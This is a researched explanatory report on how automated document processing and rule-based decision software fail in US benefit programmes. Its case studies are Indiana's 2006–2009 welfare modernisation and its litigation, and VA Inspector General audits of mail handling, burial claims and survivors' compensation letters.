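# Failure modes of automated document processing in public benefits and insurance decisions

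## How an automated benefit or insurance decision is made

Automated document processing uses software to read the documents that people send to a public agency or an insurer, such as application forms, payslips, hospital bills, doctors' letters and death certificates. The software compares them with other records and works out what the sender should receive. In some programmes, it also makes the decision and writes the letter announcing it. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has used such a system for burial claims since April 2020. The system applies a set of rules to data from the death certificate and the family's application, then produces a decision and a letter, according to *Delays in Pension Automation Updates* (2025), a review by the VA's Office of Inspector General, which audits the department.

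Automated decision systems can fail in three ways that are easy to confuse. The software may misread a document, or it may read the document correctly and then apply a wrong rule. The third failure is one of contestability, where the affected person has no practical way to learn the reasons for a decision, challenge it and have it changed. More accurate scanning does not correct a wrong rule, and neither accurate scanning nor a correct rule is much help to someone whose refusal letter never arrived.

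### Why agencies automate

Agencies automate mainly because claims arrive faster than staff can decide them. *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony to Congress by the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, the federal audit office, reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) disability programme paid over $195 billion to more than 6.9 million veterans and family members in fiscal year 2025. Claims also come in surges. In August 2010 the department began to presume that certain diseases resulted from Agent Orange, a herbicide that US forces sprayed in Vietnam, which left it with 260,000 new and previously refused claims to decide.

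VA reports that its burial system cut processing time from 75 days in 2019 to 38 days in June 2023, and the number of undecided claims from about 37,000 to about 10,000. The figures come from a VA budget submission, and VA OIG did not check them. They compare one year with another, so they cannot show how much of the gain came from the software rather than from other changes over the same period.

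US states also have a financial motive to automate. Most states with a payment error rate of 6 percent or more in food aid (the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, SNAP) will eventually have to pay 5, 10 or 15 percent of the benefits, as Blake explains in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. The national rate was 10.62 percent in fiscal year 2025. Medicaid, the public health cover for people on low incomes, is also gaining a work requirement in the states that extended it to more adults. The requirement is 80 hours of work or volunteering a month, or at least half-time study, according to PBS News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over timing of new work requirements* (2026). To check the evidence for those hours, states are spending millions of dollars on eligibility systems and verification tools, Governing's *Medicaid Work Requirements Are Becoming an IT Challenge for States*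 (2026) reported. Advocates quoted in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) see little evidence of safeguards around AI.

### Intake and extraction

An invented case illustrates the steps. Dana, a part-time warehouse worker, applies to an agency for income support. The scheme allows her $1,000 a month for living costs plus her actual rent, and subtracts her average monthly earnings. She uploads a payslip, a rent receipt for $600, and a doctor's letter limiting her to 20 hours of work a week until 30 September. The payslip shows $480 for two weeks, which is $12,480 a year or $1,040 a month. Her correct award is $1,000 + $600 − $1,040 = $560 a month. An insurance claim goes through much the same steps, with an invoice in place of the payslip and policy terms in place of the scheme's rules.

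The first step, document intake, turns an envelope, fax or upload into labelled documents in the right person's electronic file. When this step fails, Dana's receipt sits in a queue or in a stranger's file, and anyone who later opens her case sees no sign that she sent it. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Unidentifiable Mail Certification Process* (2026) reports that VA received over nine million packets of mail in 2025 and diverted nearly 69,000 to its benefits staff for manual review. Staff should search other databases, telephone the claimant or write to the return address before they certify a packet as unidentifiable. The auditors estimated that about a fifth of these certifications were wrong. One veteran's cancer claim included a social security number and a date of birth, but it still ended up among the unidentifiable mail eight days after the veteran submitted it.

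Extraction then turns the page images into named data fields, such as gross pay, pay period, rent, and the date a medical restriction ends. Agencies and insurers use three main techniques for this.

The oldest method starts with optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns an image of text into characters a computer can process. A programmer writes a template or pattern that locates each value, such as the number in a certain box or the figure after the word "Gross". This works well for forms the agency prints itself. But payslips differ between employers, and if Dana's has "Total pay" where the pattern expects "Gross", the field stays empty.

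Trained extraction models use examples instead of hand-written patterns. People label the fields on many documents, and the model learns which words and positions go with each field. It still needs OCR to supply the text and location of each word.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes the image and a plain-language instruction ("return the gross pay and the pay period") and answers in text, without a template or training on that form. *Identify, Locate, Link* (2026) points out that the model has to recognise the characters, classify them, locate them and link each label to its value from the pixels alone. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a VLM's values often come without a reliable marker of where they appeared on the page, which makes them harder to check. A VLM can also invent a value that the document does not contain.

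The techniques overlap, since developers can train a VLM further on one kind of form. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared them on 750 synthetic bank cheques using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a system returns wrong values or omits correct ones. OCR with manually written patterns scored 0.40. Five commercial systems with no training on the cheques scored between 0.86 and 0.93, and the best further-trained VLM scored 0.985. Training can also introduce errors. Every cheque in the training set bore a 2024 date, and when the researchers gave one of the trained models 400 cheques of another design, it returned the same 2024 date for all of them.

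Layout matters as much as legibility. Dana's payslip has one column for the current period ($480) and one for the year to date ($5,760). If the OCR software outputs the figures without their columns, the next program can't reliably tell which is her fortnight's pay. *Evaluating Structured Information Extraction with Open Models* (Schubert and Bießmann, 2026) found this effect on 100 academic transcripts from applicants to a German master's programme. One OCR engine that kept table rows and cell boundaries, paired with a language model, matched the best VLM in the test. Most of the other OCR combinations did far worse.

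The resulting mistakes often look plausible. Jin and colleagues show a model that confused the sender of an invoice with its recipient, and another case in which the print time was entered as the date of issue. In Dana's file, the equivalent mistakes would be entering her landlord's name in the tenant field, or the date of the doctor's letter as the end date of the restriction.

### Confidence scores and off-ramps

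The software gives each reading a confidence score, which agencies use to decide which readings a person should check. Readings that score above a chosen threshold continue without review, and the rest go to staff. Raising the threshold lets fewer errors through but takes more staff time.

Using a confidence score to decide which fields can skip human review works only if the score tracks correctness. Jin and colleagues asked two small vision-language models to extract values from invoices and advertising orders and to give their confidence in each, and found that the scores tracked correctness only weakly. They rated 0.54 to 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 means the scores separate right answers from wrong ones no better than chance and 1 means they do so perfectly. Repeating the question five times did not help, because a model often returned the same wrong value every time. When at most one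 in ten accepted values was allowed to be wrong, the models' own signals could be used to accept at most 7 percent of fields without a human check.

The researchers did better with evidence from outside the model. They tested whether separate OCR software found the same characters, whether the value appeared in that field's usual place, and whether a second VLM agreed. The combined score cleared 49 to 72 percent of fields at the same limit. A one-in-ten error limit is still loose for a benefit claim. If Dana's file has ten fields, each with an independent 10 percent chance of error, all ten are right only about 35 percent of the time.

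An off-ramp is the point at which software stops processing a case and hands it to a person. VA's burial system off-ramps a claim when it extracts no form data or a required item is missing, and in November 2024 a claim could leave automation for 98 reasons. Some are unrelated to legibility. The system cannot validate an itemised funeral bill, so a request for the cost of transporting the body should go to staff even when the software has already decided the burial allowance. An off-ramp exists only where someone has written a rule for it, and VA OIG traced wrongly refused transport claims to a missing rule.

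In end-to-end automation, no person looks at the case between the application and the decision letter; banks call the equivalent straight-through processing. The usual alternative is a "human in the loop", which Thomas defines as an arrangement where a person reviews the software's recommendation and makes the final decision. VA expects generative AI to handle document intake, classification and preliminary adjudication of disability claims. Thomas warned that because such systems are opaque, both staff and VA itself could find errors hard to detect.

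### From data fields to a decision

Data matching compares Dana's fields with records held elsewhere, such as the wages her employer reports to the tax office. The two can differ even when both are correct. Dana is paid every two weeks, so two months in the year contain three paydays. For such a month, the wage record shows $1,440 while her file shows an average of $1,040. An agency that treats the extra $400 as hidden income makes an error even if it has read both figures correctly. Matching can also attach another worker's wages to her name.

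Business rules are fixed instructions that use the checked data to determine entitlement and amount. At VA, policy staff write the requirements and the department's technology office turns them into code, so a change in the law has to pass through both before it affects a claim. Suppose the rule in Dana's scheme assumes that every payslip covers one week. Her $480 for two weeks would be counted as $2,080 a month, above the scheme's $1,600 limit, and she would get nothing even though the software read every figure correctly. A clerk might make that mistake occasionally, but the software would make it for every applicant paid fortnightly. Under the Medicaid requirement, the harmful mistake would be to treat a two-week payslip as covering a whole month. A payslip for 40 hours in two weeks supports 80 hours over four, but the rule would count only 40, half the required hours.

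Some agencies add a risk score, a model's estimate of how likely a file is to contain an error or fraud. The model uses patterns from past cases to score each file, and the scores are used to rank files for staff to check. Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that analyses SNAP cases and flags possible problems, Blake reports. In Michigan the tool helps employees go through a case line by line before the money goes out, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). A high score is a reason to check Dana's file, but it doesn't prove that the file contains an error or fraud. The mistake at this step is treating the score as a finding, for instance by withholding her money until she disproves it.

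The decision step combines the rules' result with any unresolved flags to produce either an award or an adverse decision, which may be a refusal, a reduction, a termination or a demand for repayment. The stated reason for an adverse decision can hide an earlier mistake. If intake lost the rent receipt and the system records the missing rent as zero, Dana's calculation becomes $1,000 − $1,040, and the agency refuses her for having too much income.

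### Notice, appeal and recovery

The notice is the letter that tells the claimant the decision. VA's manual requires it to state the decision. After a refusal, it must also say what the claimant would need for the claim to succeed, and after an award it must give the start date and the rates. A notice can omit information the claimant needs to spot an error. If Dana's letter states only that her income exceeds the limit, she has no way to see that the agency counted no rent. A notice can also fail to arrive. VA OIG's *VBA Did Not Ensure Employees Sent Some Letters* (2024) reports that VA employees prepared some decision letters and never sent them.

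In an appeal, the person submits an objection and evidence, and a reviewer confirms or changes the decision. The appeal goes wrong when the reviewer runs the same fields through the same rules without opening the original documents, and so gets the same answer.

For people who already receive welfare in the United States, part of this protection is a constitutional right. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City residents challenged a procedure that let officials stop their aid after a paper review and hold a full hearing only afterwards. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the hearing must come first, because stopping aid during a dispute may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live". The recipient must receive timely notice with detailed reasons and be allowed to present evidence orally, question adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer. An impartial official who took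 no part in the original determination must decide, and should give reasons and indicate the evidence relied on. The Court accepted that the state would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people in the meantime, but judged that the recipient's interest clearly outweighed this cost. Justice Black dissented, objecting that the government would have to keep paying money it did not owe. The ruling concerns benefits already being paid, so it does not settle what Dana may demand on a first application. In 1976 the Court declined to require the same kind of hearing before social security disability benefits stop.

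People who keep receiving benefits during an appeal can also owe money if they lose. Under the federal Medicaid rules in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), an agency that wins the hearing may recover the cost of services it provided only because of the appeal.

The last step is recovering overpayments. If past payments are found to have been too high, the agency demands repayment or deducts the money from future benefits. Suppose the software had read Dana's $480 as $430. Her award would have been about $108 a month too high, and after a year the agency could ask her to repay about $1,300, even though she had sent in a correct payslip.

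### Who bears the cost of a wrong decision

Wrongful refusals, including benefits wrongly cut or stopped, harm the applicant immediately. Dana loses $560 a month until someone corrects the mistake, and the agency may never learn of it unless she appeals. Official statistics can miss such cases. The SNAP payment error rate comes from a sample of households that receive benefits, according to *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed*, an analysis by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a US think tank. A family turned away by mistake is therefore not in the sample, and a state can lower its rate without correcting a single wrongful refusal. Kevin Thompson, a financial executive whom Blake quotes, expects that stricter verification could cut state spending partly by keeping out people who qualify.

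The public initially bears the cost of wrongful payments. The household bears it if the agency claims the money back, often after the household has spent the money on food or rent.

A wrongful debt is a demand for money that the person does not owe, such as the $400 from Dana's month with three paydays. She can pay it or look for old payslips to prove the agency wrong. The error burdens the agency only if she objects.

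## Indiana, 2006–2009: missing papers treated as refusal to cooperate

Indiana's welfare modernisation went wrong at document intake, and most of what followed made the original mistake harder to find. Governor Mitch Daniels had called the state's system the worst in America, and his officials wanted people to apply online or by phone instead of visiting a county office. In December 2006 the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM, according to the Indiana Supreme Court in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016). IBM led a group of contractors that included Affiliated Computer Services (ACS). The contract covered Medicaid, food stamps (now SNAP) and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which pays cash to poor families with children.

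According to The Nation's *Want to Cut Welfare?*, Florida had already replaced caseworkers with online questionnaires in 2004, and many people there lost benefits over missed telephone interviews and faxed documents. Texas cancelled a similar two-county pilot in 2007, the year Indiana's began.

### Call centres in place of caseworkers

Under the old system, each household had a caseworker who held interviews, recorded changes, answered questions and usually had the paper file at hand. In March 2007, about 70 percent of the staff of the Family and Social Services Administration (FSSA), the state's welfare agency, became ACS employees, according to *Perdue v. Murphy* (Court of Appeals of Indiana, 2010). The new system began operating in 12 counties that October, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 in May 2008, bringing the total to 59 of the state's 92 counties.

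In those counties, nobody had their own caseworker. Staff took tasks from a computerised queue, so whoever was free handled the next task and no one saw the whole case. Problems with calls and late applications appeared immediately in the first 12 counties, but the state approved the next stages. The rollout stopped at 59 counties, and in October 2009 the state gave notice that it was ending the contract.

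### How a lost paper became a failure to cooperate

A claim started with a telephone interview scheduled by the agency's computer. The claimant then received Form 2032, a checklist on which staff ticked the proof they wanted, such as proof of residence or utility costs. She faxed or posted copies with her Social Security number on each one. A worker scanned each document and used a barcode, a case number or the Social Security number to attach it to her electronic file. If the file was missing any required proof at the deadline, the agency refused the application or stopped the benefit, and gave the decision a three-digit reason code.

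The last step could be right only if the documents had been scanned and filed correctly. The Court of Appeals of Indiana cites an estimate that 1.2 percent of documents received remained "un-indexed", meaning that nobody had matched them to a case. If each document ran the same independent risk, a household that sent ten would have had about an 11 percent chance of losing at least one. The estimate leaves out papers that staff attached to the wrong case, or matched to the right one after the deadline. Wu, in *Welfare Cuts and Well-Being*, adds that the system made people resubmit all their eligibility documents and had a zero-tolerance policy for errors, so households had more papers that could go missing and less leeway when one did.

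Claimants in Muncie, the largest city in the pilot area, faxed their papers to a processing centre in Marion, 40 miles away. So many papers disappeared that advocates called it "the black hole in Marion", The Nation reports. One page that was too dark to read, damaged in transmission or filed under the wrong case was enough for a refusal, even if dozens of others had arrived. The state made similar complaints in March 2009, when it sent IBM a list of 36 problems that included incorrectly categorised document images and incomplete data gathering. As with the VA packets that staff wrongly certified as unidentifiable, the centre could receive a paper without adding it to the claimant's case.

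The agency's reason for such a refusal was often "failure to cooperate in establishing eligibility", code 309. Lawyers for the claimants identified four ways in which that finding could be wrong:

- The claimant had sent the document on time, but the agency had no record of receiving it.
- The agency had asked for something it had no legal right to request.
- The claimant had sent a different document with the same information, and the agency had not accepted it.
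- The agency had never properly asked for the document.

In each case the file looked much as it would have if the claimant had refused outright, with a requirement still unmet. The code recorded a conclusion about the claimant's conduct based only on a gap in the agency's own records. To tell a refusal from a lost document, someone would have had to search the unmatched papers or call the claimant. A caseworker with a paper file might have done that, but after the change, according to The Nation, workers no longer had authority to take independent steps to help people complete their proof.

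A claim could fail even if the scans were legible, because a rule treated a missing document as the claimant's fault. The Court of Appeals of Indiana pointed out that claimants carried the risk. A claimant who had kept copies of everything, with proof of sending, might win on appeal. The new procedure had in effect shifted the job of keeping paper records from the agency to people on welfare.

### Two people who lost benefits

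Sheila Perdue had received food stamps and disability Medicaid for three or four years when the agency told her in December 2007 that she had to renew both. She has severe nerve damage in both ears and could not hear the telephone interviewer properly. She asked to meet in person, but the interviewer told her she could not. She took her papers to an agency help centre, where staff refused to help her with the forms, so she completed them as best she could and sent them in.

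In January 2008 Perdue received a letter saying that she had lost her food stamps for not returning a signed form and for a rise in unearned income. It also ended her Medicaid for "failure to cooperate" in establishing eligibility and verifying income. She did not know what she had failed to do, and she did not appeal. This account comes from her complaint, but the state offered no competing facts. It remains unclear whether the agency lost a paper or she left one out in the Medicaid case, because the reasons given for that decision named no document.

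Christina King, a working mother of three with diabetes, lost her Medicaid during the changeover and could not afford insulin for seven months. She told a public meeting in Muncie in May 2008 that she had spent two days in intensive care. The Nation, which reported her testimony, does not give the agency's reason for ending her coverage.

### Refusals and enrolment

By 2009 more than a million Indiana residents had been refused or had lost food stamps, Medicaid or cash aid. The Nation reports that denials rose 54 percent over the previous three years, which implies an earlier total of roughly 650,000. These figures can't show how much of the rise the new system caused, because they cover the whole state, including the counties that kept their caseworkers, and because a recession brought in many more applications, some from people who did not qualify.

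As a rough check, the number of households on food stamps in Delaware County, which includes Muncie, had fallen by more than 7 percent by February 2008, while requests for food assistance across Indiana had risen by 4 percent.

Better evidence comes from the unfinished rollout, which left some counties with the system and others without it during the same recession. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, compared the two groups over time using the records of nearly 3 million recipients. They found that automation had reduced enrolment after one year by 15 percent in food stamps, 24 percent in TANF and 4 percent in Medicaid. Their method assumes that enrolment in the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel paths, which they checked in several ways. The figures measure enrolment, not refusals, and include the effects of long telephone queues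 and missed interviews as well as lost papers. Neither Wu and Meyer nor the courts worked out how many people lost benefits because of a missing document alone.

At first application, the people the system kept out were on average less needy, which is some evidence that it was screening out people who did not qualify or did not much need the money. But those who dropped out at renewal had lower earlier incomes, less education and more disability than those who stayed, which makes it hard to believe that renewal was mostly catching ineligible people. Four years after the state abandoned the system, Medicaid enrolment in the affected counties was still 2 percent below that in the others.

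### Perdue v. Gargano

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Indiana sued the agency in March 2008 on behalf of Perdue and classes of people refused or cut off for such reasons. The trial judge found the notices adequate, the Court of Appeals disagreed, and the Indiana Supreme Court settled the question in March 2012 in *Perdue v. Gargano*.

Each notice had a toll-free telephone number at the top and listed the applicant's name, the programme, the application date, and one or more codes with a standard phrase beside each. The claimants challenged six of the codes, including "Failure to cooperate in verifying income" and "Failure to verify Indiana residency". The notices did not identify the document that the agency thought was missing.

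The state's main defence was that people already had the details, because Form 2032 had listed what they must send and they could read it alongside the refusal. The court answered that information sent before a decision cannot explain that decision, and that leaving applicants to deduce the reason was "no process at all". Due process under the US Constitution required the agency to give the individual facts behind the refusal, in enough detail for the person to check whether the agency was right. Providing a telephone number was not enough either, because the agency had the duty to explain and could not make claimants call to learn the reasons.

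US Supreme Court precedent allows less detailed notice when a benefit stops through an inadvertent error. The Indiana judges read this exception narrowly. Although a fax may have been lost by accident, the agency had refused the claim deliberately, based on what it believed the file showed.

The judges also saw little burden on the state, since staff must know why they are refusing a claim and need only write it down. In the lower court, the agency's lawyer could not explain why a caseworker would be unable to name the missing item. A claimant told only that she failed to cooperate has to prove that she sent everything, but if she knows the agency has no November payslip, she can send it again.

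The state won on two other points. Federal law bars a household from food stamps if it "refuses to cooperate", and the claimants argued that a state therefore could not deny benefits for a failure to cooperate that fell short of refusal. The court disagreed, reading the refusal rule as one bar among several. Under the regulations, a household refuses to cooperate only if it is able to cooperate and clearly shows that it will not, and missing an interview does not count. But the regulations also let a state deny an application that a household has left incomplete, if the state has given all the help it is required to give. The claimants had not argued that Indiana gave too little help, so the court did not decide whether it had.

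Perdue herself won a ruling that the agency had to make reasonable accommodations for her disability while she applied. She did not first have to prove that she qualified for benefits, since the application is meant to determine that. But the state won a reversal of the order to give her a caseworker, because other accommodations might be enough.

By then the agency had stopped using code 309, but it had not promised to stop permanently. The ACLU of Indiana, which represented the claimants, says the ruling led the agency to change how it handled applications.

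### State v. IBM

In July 2009 IBM agreed to a plan to correct the problems. The federal Medicaid agency had also written to the state about wrongful removals from the programme and refusals without proper notice of appeal rights. That September the state chose a "hybrid" system, which returned decisions to local offices and restored more in-person contact. Announcing the cancellation, Daniels called the original plan a "flawed concept that simply did not work out in practice". The state and IBM sued each other on the same day in May 2010, in a separate case that decided who would pay for the failure.

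IBM blamed the recession, the floods of 2008 and a surge of applications after the state added a new health insurance plan to its work. It cited officials' praise, including Daniels's remark in December 2008 that the system was "far better than what preceded it". The Court of Appeals noted in a 2014 opinion, published by the legal database vLex, that IBM argued the state's plan was doomed to fail but had taken $437 million while assuring the state that it could do the job.

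In 2012 Judge David Dreyer found no breach serious enough to justify ending the contract and awarded IBM about $52 million, though he wrote that "Neither party deserves to win this case", according to The Indiana Lawyer's *State must pay $52M over terminated welfare contract*. In 2016 the Indiana Supreme Court reversed him on the breach. It found that IBM's numerous repeated failures were together serious enough, though no single one was decisive. IBM had not used the contract's procedures for claiming relief after a recession or a flood, and the state had already paid it extra for the new insurance plan. Several of IBM's own executives had admitted that the state had reason to be dissatisfied in 2009. The court also adopted the appeal judges' reasoning that IBM presumably would not have signed if it had thought the design concept unworkable.

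That answer settles a contract dispute, but it doesn't show that IBM's work, rather than the state's plan, caused people to lose benefits. The Indiana Lawyer's *Ruling for IBM likely first act in legal epic* reported that Daniels argued changing vendors had been essential and said the backlog of cases had fallen 81 percent since IBM left. But the state had changed the design at about the same time, so the drop doesn't show whether IBM's work or the state's original plan was the cause.

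In August 2017 Judge Heather Welch set the state's damages at $128 million. She deducted what the state owed IBM, mostly $49.5 million for subcontracts and equipment, and ordered the company to pay $78.2 million (Callahan and Davies, 2017). The Indiana Supreme Court upheld the award in *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (2019). On rehearing that October, the court changed only the date from which IBM could claim interest on its share.

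Justice Geoffrey Slaughter dissented on the damages. Of the $128 million, $125 million was for moving to the hybrid system, which IBM had never agreed to build. He would have capped those costs at $3 million, which would have left the state owing IBM money.

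## United States veterans' claims: audits of a system that reads documents and writes decisions

Nobody worked out how many people in Indiana lost benefits over papers that had in fact arrived, but estimates of that kind exist for the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Its Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) draws random samples of finished cases, reopens the files and checks the work against the law and VA's manual. Four of these audits, published between September 2023 and August 2026, concern the Veterans Benefits Administration, the part of VA that pays compensation, pensions and burial costs. They cover the mailroom, the business rules, the decision letters and the summaries that staff read before they decide.

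The auditors' definition of "error" covers both a family that never got its money and a form listed without its date, so a high error rate does not always mean that many people lost benefits.

### Mail that staff could have matched to a veteran

When VA's mail software cannot match a packet to a claimant or a claims folder, it sends the packet to contractors for review. If they cannot identify the sender either, the packet goes to VA employees, the only people allowed to certify it as unidentifiable. In 2025 they did so for about 20,750 packets, about 30 percent of those they received.

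For its August 2026 audit, VA OIG examined 269 of the more than 164,000 packets that employees had certified between July 2018 and March 2025. The auditors deliberately included many packets with forms that could affect disability benefits, then weighted the results to represent the whole queue. They estimated that about 35,100 packets, or 21 percent, contained enough information to identify the claimant, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 29 percent.

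Three people sign off each packet. A claims assistant searches VA's databases and certifies that nobody can identify the sender. A supervisor must repeat the search and also certify the packet, but one admitted certifying steps they had not performed, to meet the manual's requirements. A records management officer confirms that both certifications exist but does not have to search. In both of the audit's sets of counts of staff equipment, at least 40 percent of claims assistants had no phone for calling claimants. At least a quarter had no access to the system that shows veterans' hospital records. They could ask a colleague to look, but no rule required anyone to record the search, so the auditors could not tell whether anybody had searched.

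One Vietnam-era veteran applied in February 2019 for compensation for a back condition, high blood pressure and diabetes. He gave his service dates and named the VA hospital in Jackson, Mississippi, where he had been a patient since 2007. An employee certified that they had checked the hospital system, but VA still wrote to ask him for proof of service, which that system would have shown. All three officials then signed off on the packet as unidentifiable. VA processed the claim in March 2026, seven years after he applied, and only after the auditors had reported it. He received no additional benefits.

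The veteran whose cancer claim carried his social security number lost about $34,800 because VA paid him from February 2024, when he applied again, instead of from June 2023.

VA OIG estimated the total underpayment at no less than $822,000, a cautious figure based on only 13 sampled cases. An estimated 3,800 packets contained claim forms that employees had missed. Indiana families at least received a refusal, however vague, that they could appeal, but someone whose claim sits among the unidentifiable mail has no decision to challenge and may assume that VA is still working on the claim.

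Employees made these mistakes while handling what the software had passed to them. The auditors did not test whether better software would have matched the packets sooner, so their figures do not show how much of the problem began with the automation. VA's own quality checks could not have shown this either, because only 208 of the 6,084 reviews of claims assistants' work in fiscal year 2025 dealt with mail packets, and none dealt with unidentifiable mail.

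VA began speeding up contractors' access to hospital records in August 2025. It has accepted the auditors' five recommendations, one of them only in principle, with target dates as late as July 2027. The auditors found no significant improvement in the packets they checked in June and July 2026.

### Burial claims: the law changed before the software did

When an eligible veteran dies, VA pays allowances for the funeral and the plot and reimburses the cost of transporting the body to the grave. For the July 2025 audit, VA OIG reviewed 150 burial claims that the automated system had completed between 5 January 2023 and 31 March 2024, all from eligible claimants whose files contained a funeral bill. The auditors estimated that 10,300 of 12,500 such claims (83 percent) contained an error, and that VA had underpaid the family in about 2,000 of the 12,500 (16 percent), by $1.9 million in total.

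The 83 percent does not describe burial claims in general, because files with a funeral bill are the most likely to include a transport cost. The system made errors on transport in 79 percent of claims, but handled 90 percent of funeral allowances and 95 percent of plot allowances correctly. The software cannot check the bill, so it relies on the claimant's answer to a question on the form. If the answer is "yes" or blank, the software should take the claim out of automated processing.

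The auditors sorted the transport errors into three groups, with some claims in more than one:

- In about 4,000 claims (32 percent), the software refused the cost, although the claimant was eligible and had attached the required proof.
- In about 1,300 claims (11 percent), the claimant had answered "yes" or left the question blank and had attached proof, but VA never paid. These families lost about $743,000.
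- In about 4,700 claims (38 percent), VA made no decision on transport, and the letter to the family did not mention it.

VA had corrected the outright refusals before the auditors looked. One surviving spouse claimed in June 2023 and within 17 days received the funeral and plot allowances but was refused the transport cost. Staff paid the missing $655 in September. Claimants can see a refusal in a letter and object to it, but the software also left out payments without mentioning them, and those errors lasted longer. A veteran's child left the transport question blank in May 2023 but enclosed a bill showing $495. The software paid the funeral allowance ten days later and did nothing about the rest. VA corrected the mistake only in January 2025, after the auditors pointed it out.

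About 2,900 of the claims without a transport decision came from people who had ticked "no". Most probably had no such cost to claim, so the 38 percent figure overstates the harm, though VA's procedures still require a decision. More than half of the lost $1.9 million came from errors unrelated to transport, presumably in the funeral and plot allowances, where the system sometimes failed to recognise an eligible claimant or to consider the higher rate for a death connected with military service.

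The wrong refusals followed an act of January 2021 that extended the transport benefit, from 5 January 2023, to veterans buried outside national and other covered veterans' cemeteries. VA's Pension and Fiduciary Service, which writes the business rules for these benefits, asked for a software update in August 2022. But the service and VA's lawyers had both overlooked how far the act widened eligibility, and the lawyers noticed only in March 2023. A VA quality check that month found errors in 9 of 45 claims, including the first error of this kind, and later checks found more of them. The software applied the old law to new claims for seven months, until the corrected rule began operating in August 2023. Staff finished rechecking about 5,600 claims in February 2024.

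The missing transport decisions took longer to fix. VA staff had identified the defect by August 2022, but the update to correct it was still pending in December 2024. Each quarter, several parts of VA submit requests to the same technology office, which decides what it can complete. Officials responsible for the burial system told the auditors that faster updates and more resources would help.

In about 900 other claims, the claimant ticked "no" to the transport question but enclosed a bill that showed a transport cost. These costs came to about $476,000. In August 2023, one surviving spouse ticked "no" and attached a bill that included $735 for transport. The software neither paid the $735 nor passed the claim to a person.

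VA's manual contradicted itself on such cases. One passage allowed staff to treat a transport cost as claimed if it appeared on a funeral bill sent with the form, while another required them to refuse it if the claimant had ticked "no". The software in effect followed the second passage, because it could read the form but not the bill. A VA analyst defended the result, saying that claimants vouch for their answers by signing. A manager at the Philadelphia centre that handles these claims disagreed and would have paid, because the bill showed the cost and the long application confuses people.

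The analyst's argument is reasonable when the form is the only evidence, but much weaker when VA already holds a document that contradicts the form, and when the question is easy to misread. Claimants had to state whether they were "responsible for" the transport expenses, and someone who had already paid the funeral home could answer "no" in good faith. VA rejected the auditors' finding in November 2024. A month later it told its pension centres that a bill could count as a claim despite a ticked "no", but maintained that the earlier decisions had followed the policy of the time. In April 2025 it rewrote the manual and requested three software changes, including one for conflicts between the form and the bill. Two of the three had not been made when the audit was published.

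### Survivors' compensation: mostly sound grants, deficient letters

Dependency and Indemnity Compensation is a monthly payment to the families of people who died in the line of duty or from a service-related injury or illness. If a claim satisfies every rule, VA software processes and grants it from start to finish. The software cannot deny claims, and any it cannot grant go to staff.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) used two samples of 80 grants made between September 2023 and August 2024. One covered deaths in which high blood pressure was a main or contributing cause, and the other covered deaths from other causes. The evidence supported most of the grants, but the auditors projected that at least 8,000 of about 8,100 decisions or their letters were deficient in some way.

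| Deficiency | Sampled decisions affected, of 160 | Estimate, of about 8,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision did not list the evidence as required | 160 | At least 8,000 |
| Decision lacked the full written explanation then required | 159 | At least 7,900 |
| Letter did not describe the evidence as required | 145 | At least 7,000 |
| Letter omitted findings in the survivor's favour | 145 | At least 7,000 |
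| Internal summary sheet listed items in the wrong order | 134 | About 6,500 |
| VA paid the wrong amount or the wrong person | 9 | At least 190 |

The headline of Public Radio East's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026) is therefore misleading. Nearly every family received deficient paperwork, but far fewer were paid the wrong amount. Because nine cases are a small basis for a projection, the auditors reported only that wrong payments affected at least 2 percent of decisions and totaled at least $2.7 million. That total includes both overpayments and underpayments. In some cases the software granted compensation for a death unrelated to military service or did not verify that the claimant was eligible. In others it set the wrong start date or left out the extra amount for a caregiver's help.

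#### What the letters left out

Federal law requires VA to summarise the evidence it considered. Most automated decisions listed only the death certificate, often omitting evidence such as proof that the claimant was the surviving spouse. The letters described evidence vaguely, for example as "The application", without giving the form number or the date VA received it. That date can affect when payments should begin, so without it even a successful claimant has little chance of noticing a wrong start date.

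VA must also tell claimants which findings went in their favour, such as a finding that the death was connected with service. Such a finding binds later VA decision-makers unless it contains a clear and unmistakable error, so a survivor could cite it if VA reopened the case years later. The automated letters had a section titled "Findings of Facts", but it typically referred the reader to a standard attachment that set out the legal criteria. Like the Indiana notices, the letters gave the general rule without the facts of the family's own case.

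VA had known about the missing evidence for years. In April 2020 an analyst used VA's defect-tracking system to report that automated decisions listed only the death certificate. The Pension and Fiduciary Service took no action and closed the report the same month. It reasoned that the letter would mention the application and the decision would mention the death certificate, and that this was enough to satisfy the law. The auditors found the same omission in every decision they sampled. (They date the start of this automation to May 2020, but VA's reply dates it to November 2019, which would explain how the analyst could report the defect in April.)

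The quality checks missed the problem because they were not designed to catch it. For decisions made by staff, reviewers use a checklist that covers the evidence, the reasoning and the content of the notice. The checklist for automated decisions mainly covers whether the software extracted the data correctly and followed its rules, and whether the claim should have been granted. A decision can therefore pass even if the rules produce an incomplete letter.

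#### VA's objections

VA accepted the recommendation to revise the checklist but said that it would never match the one for staff decisions, which is meant to catch variation between people. VA argued that software following fixed rules does not vary in that way. This is partly right, since there is little point in searching thousands of identical letters for individual errors. But a fault in the template affects every letter, so checking even one against the full legal requirements would have exposed the omission.

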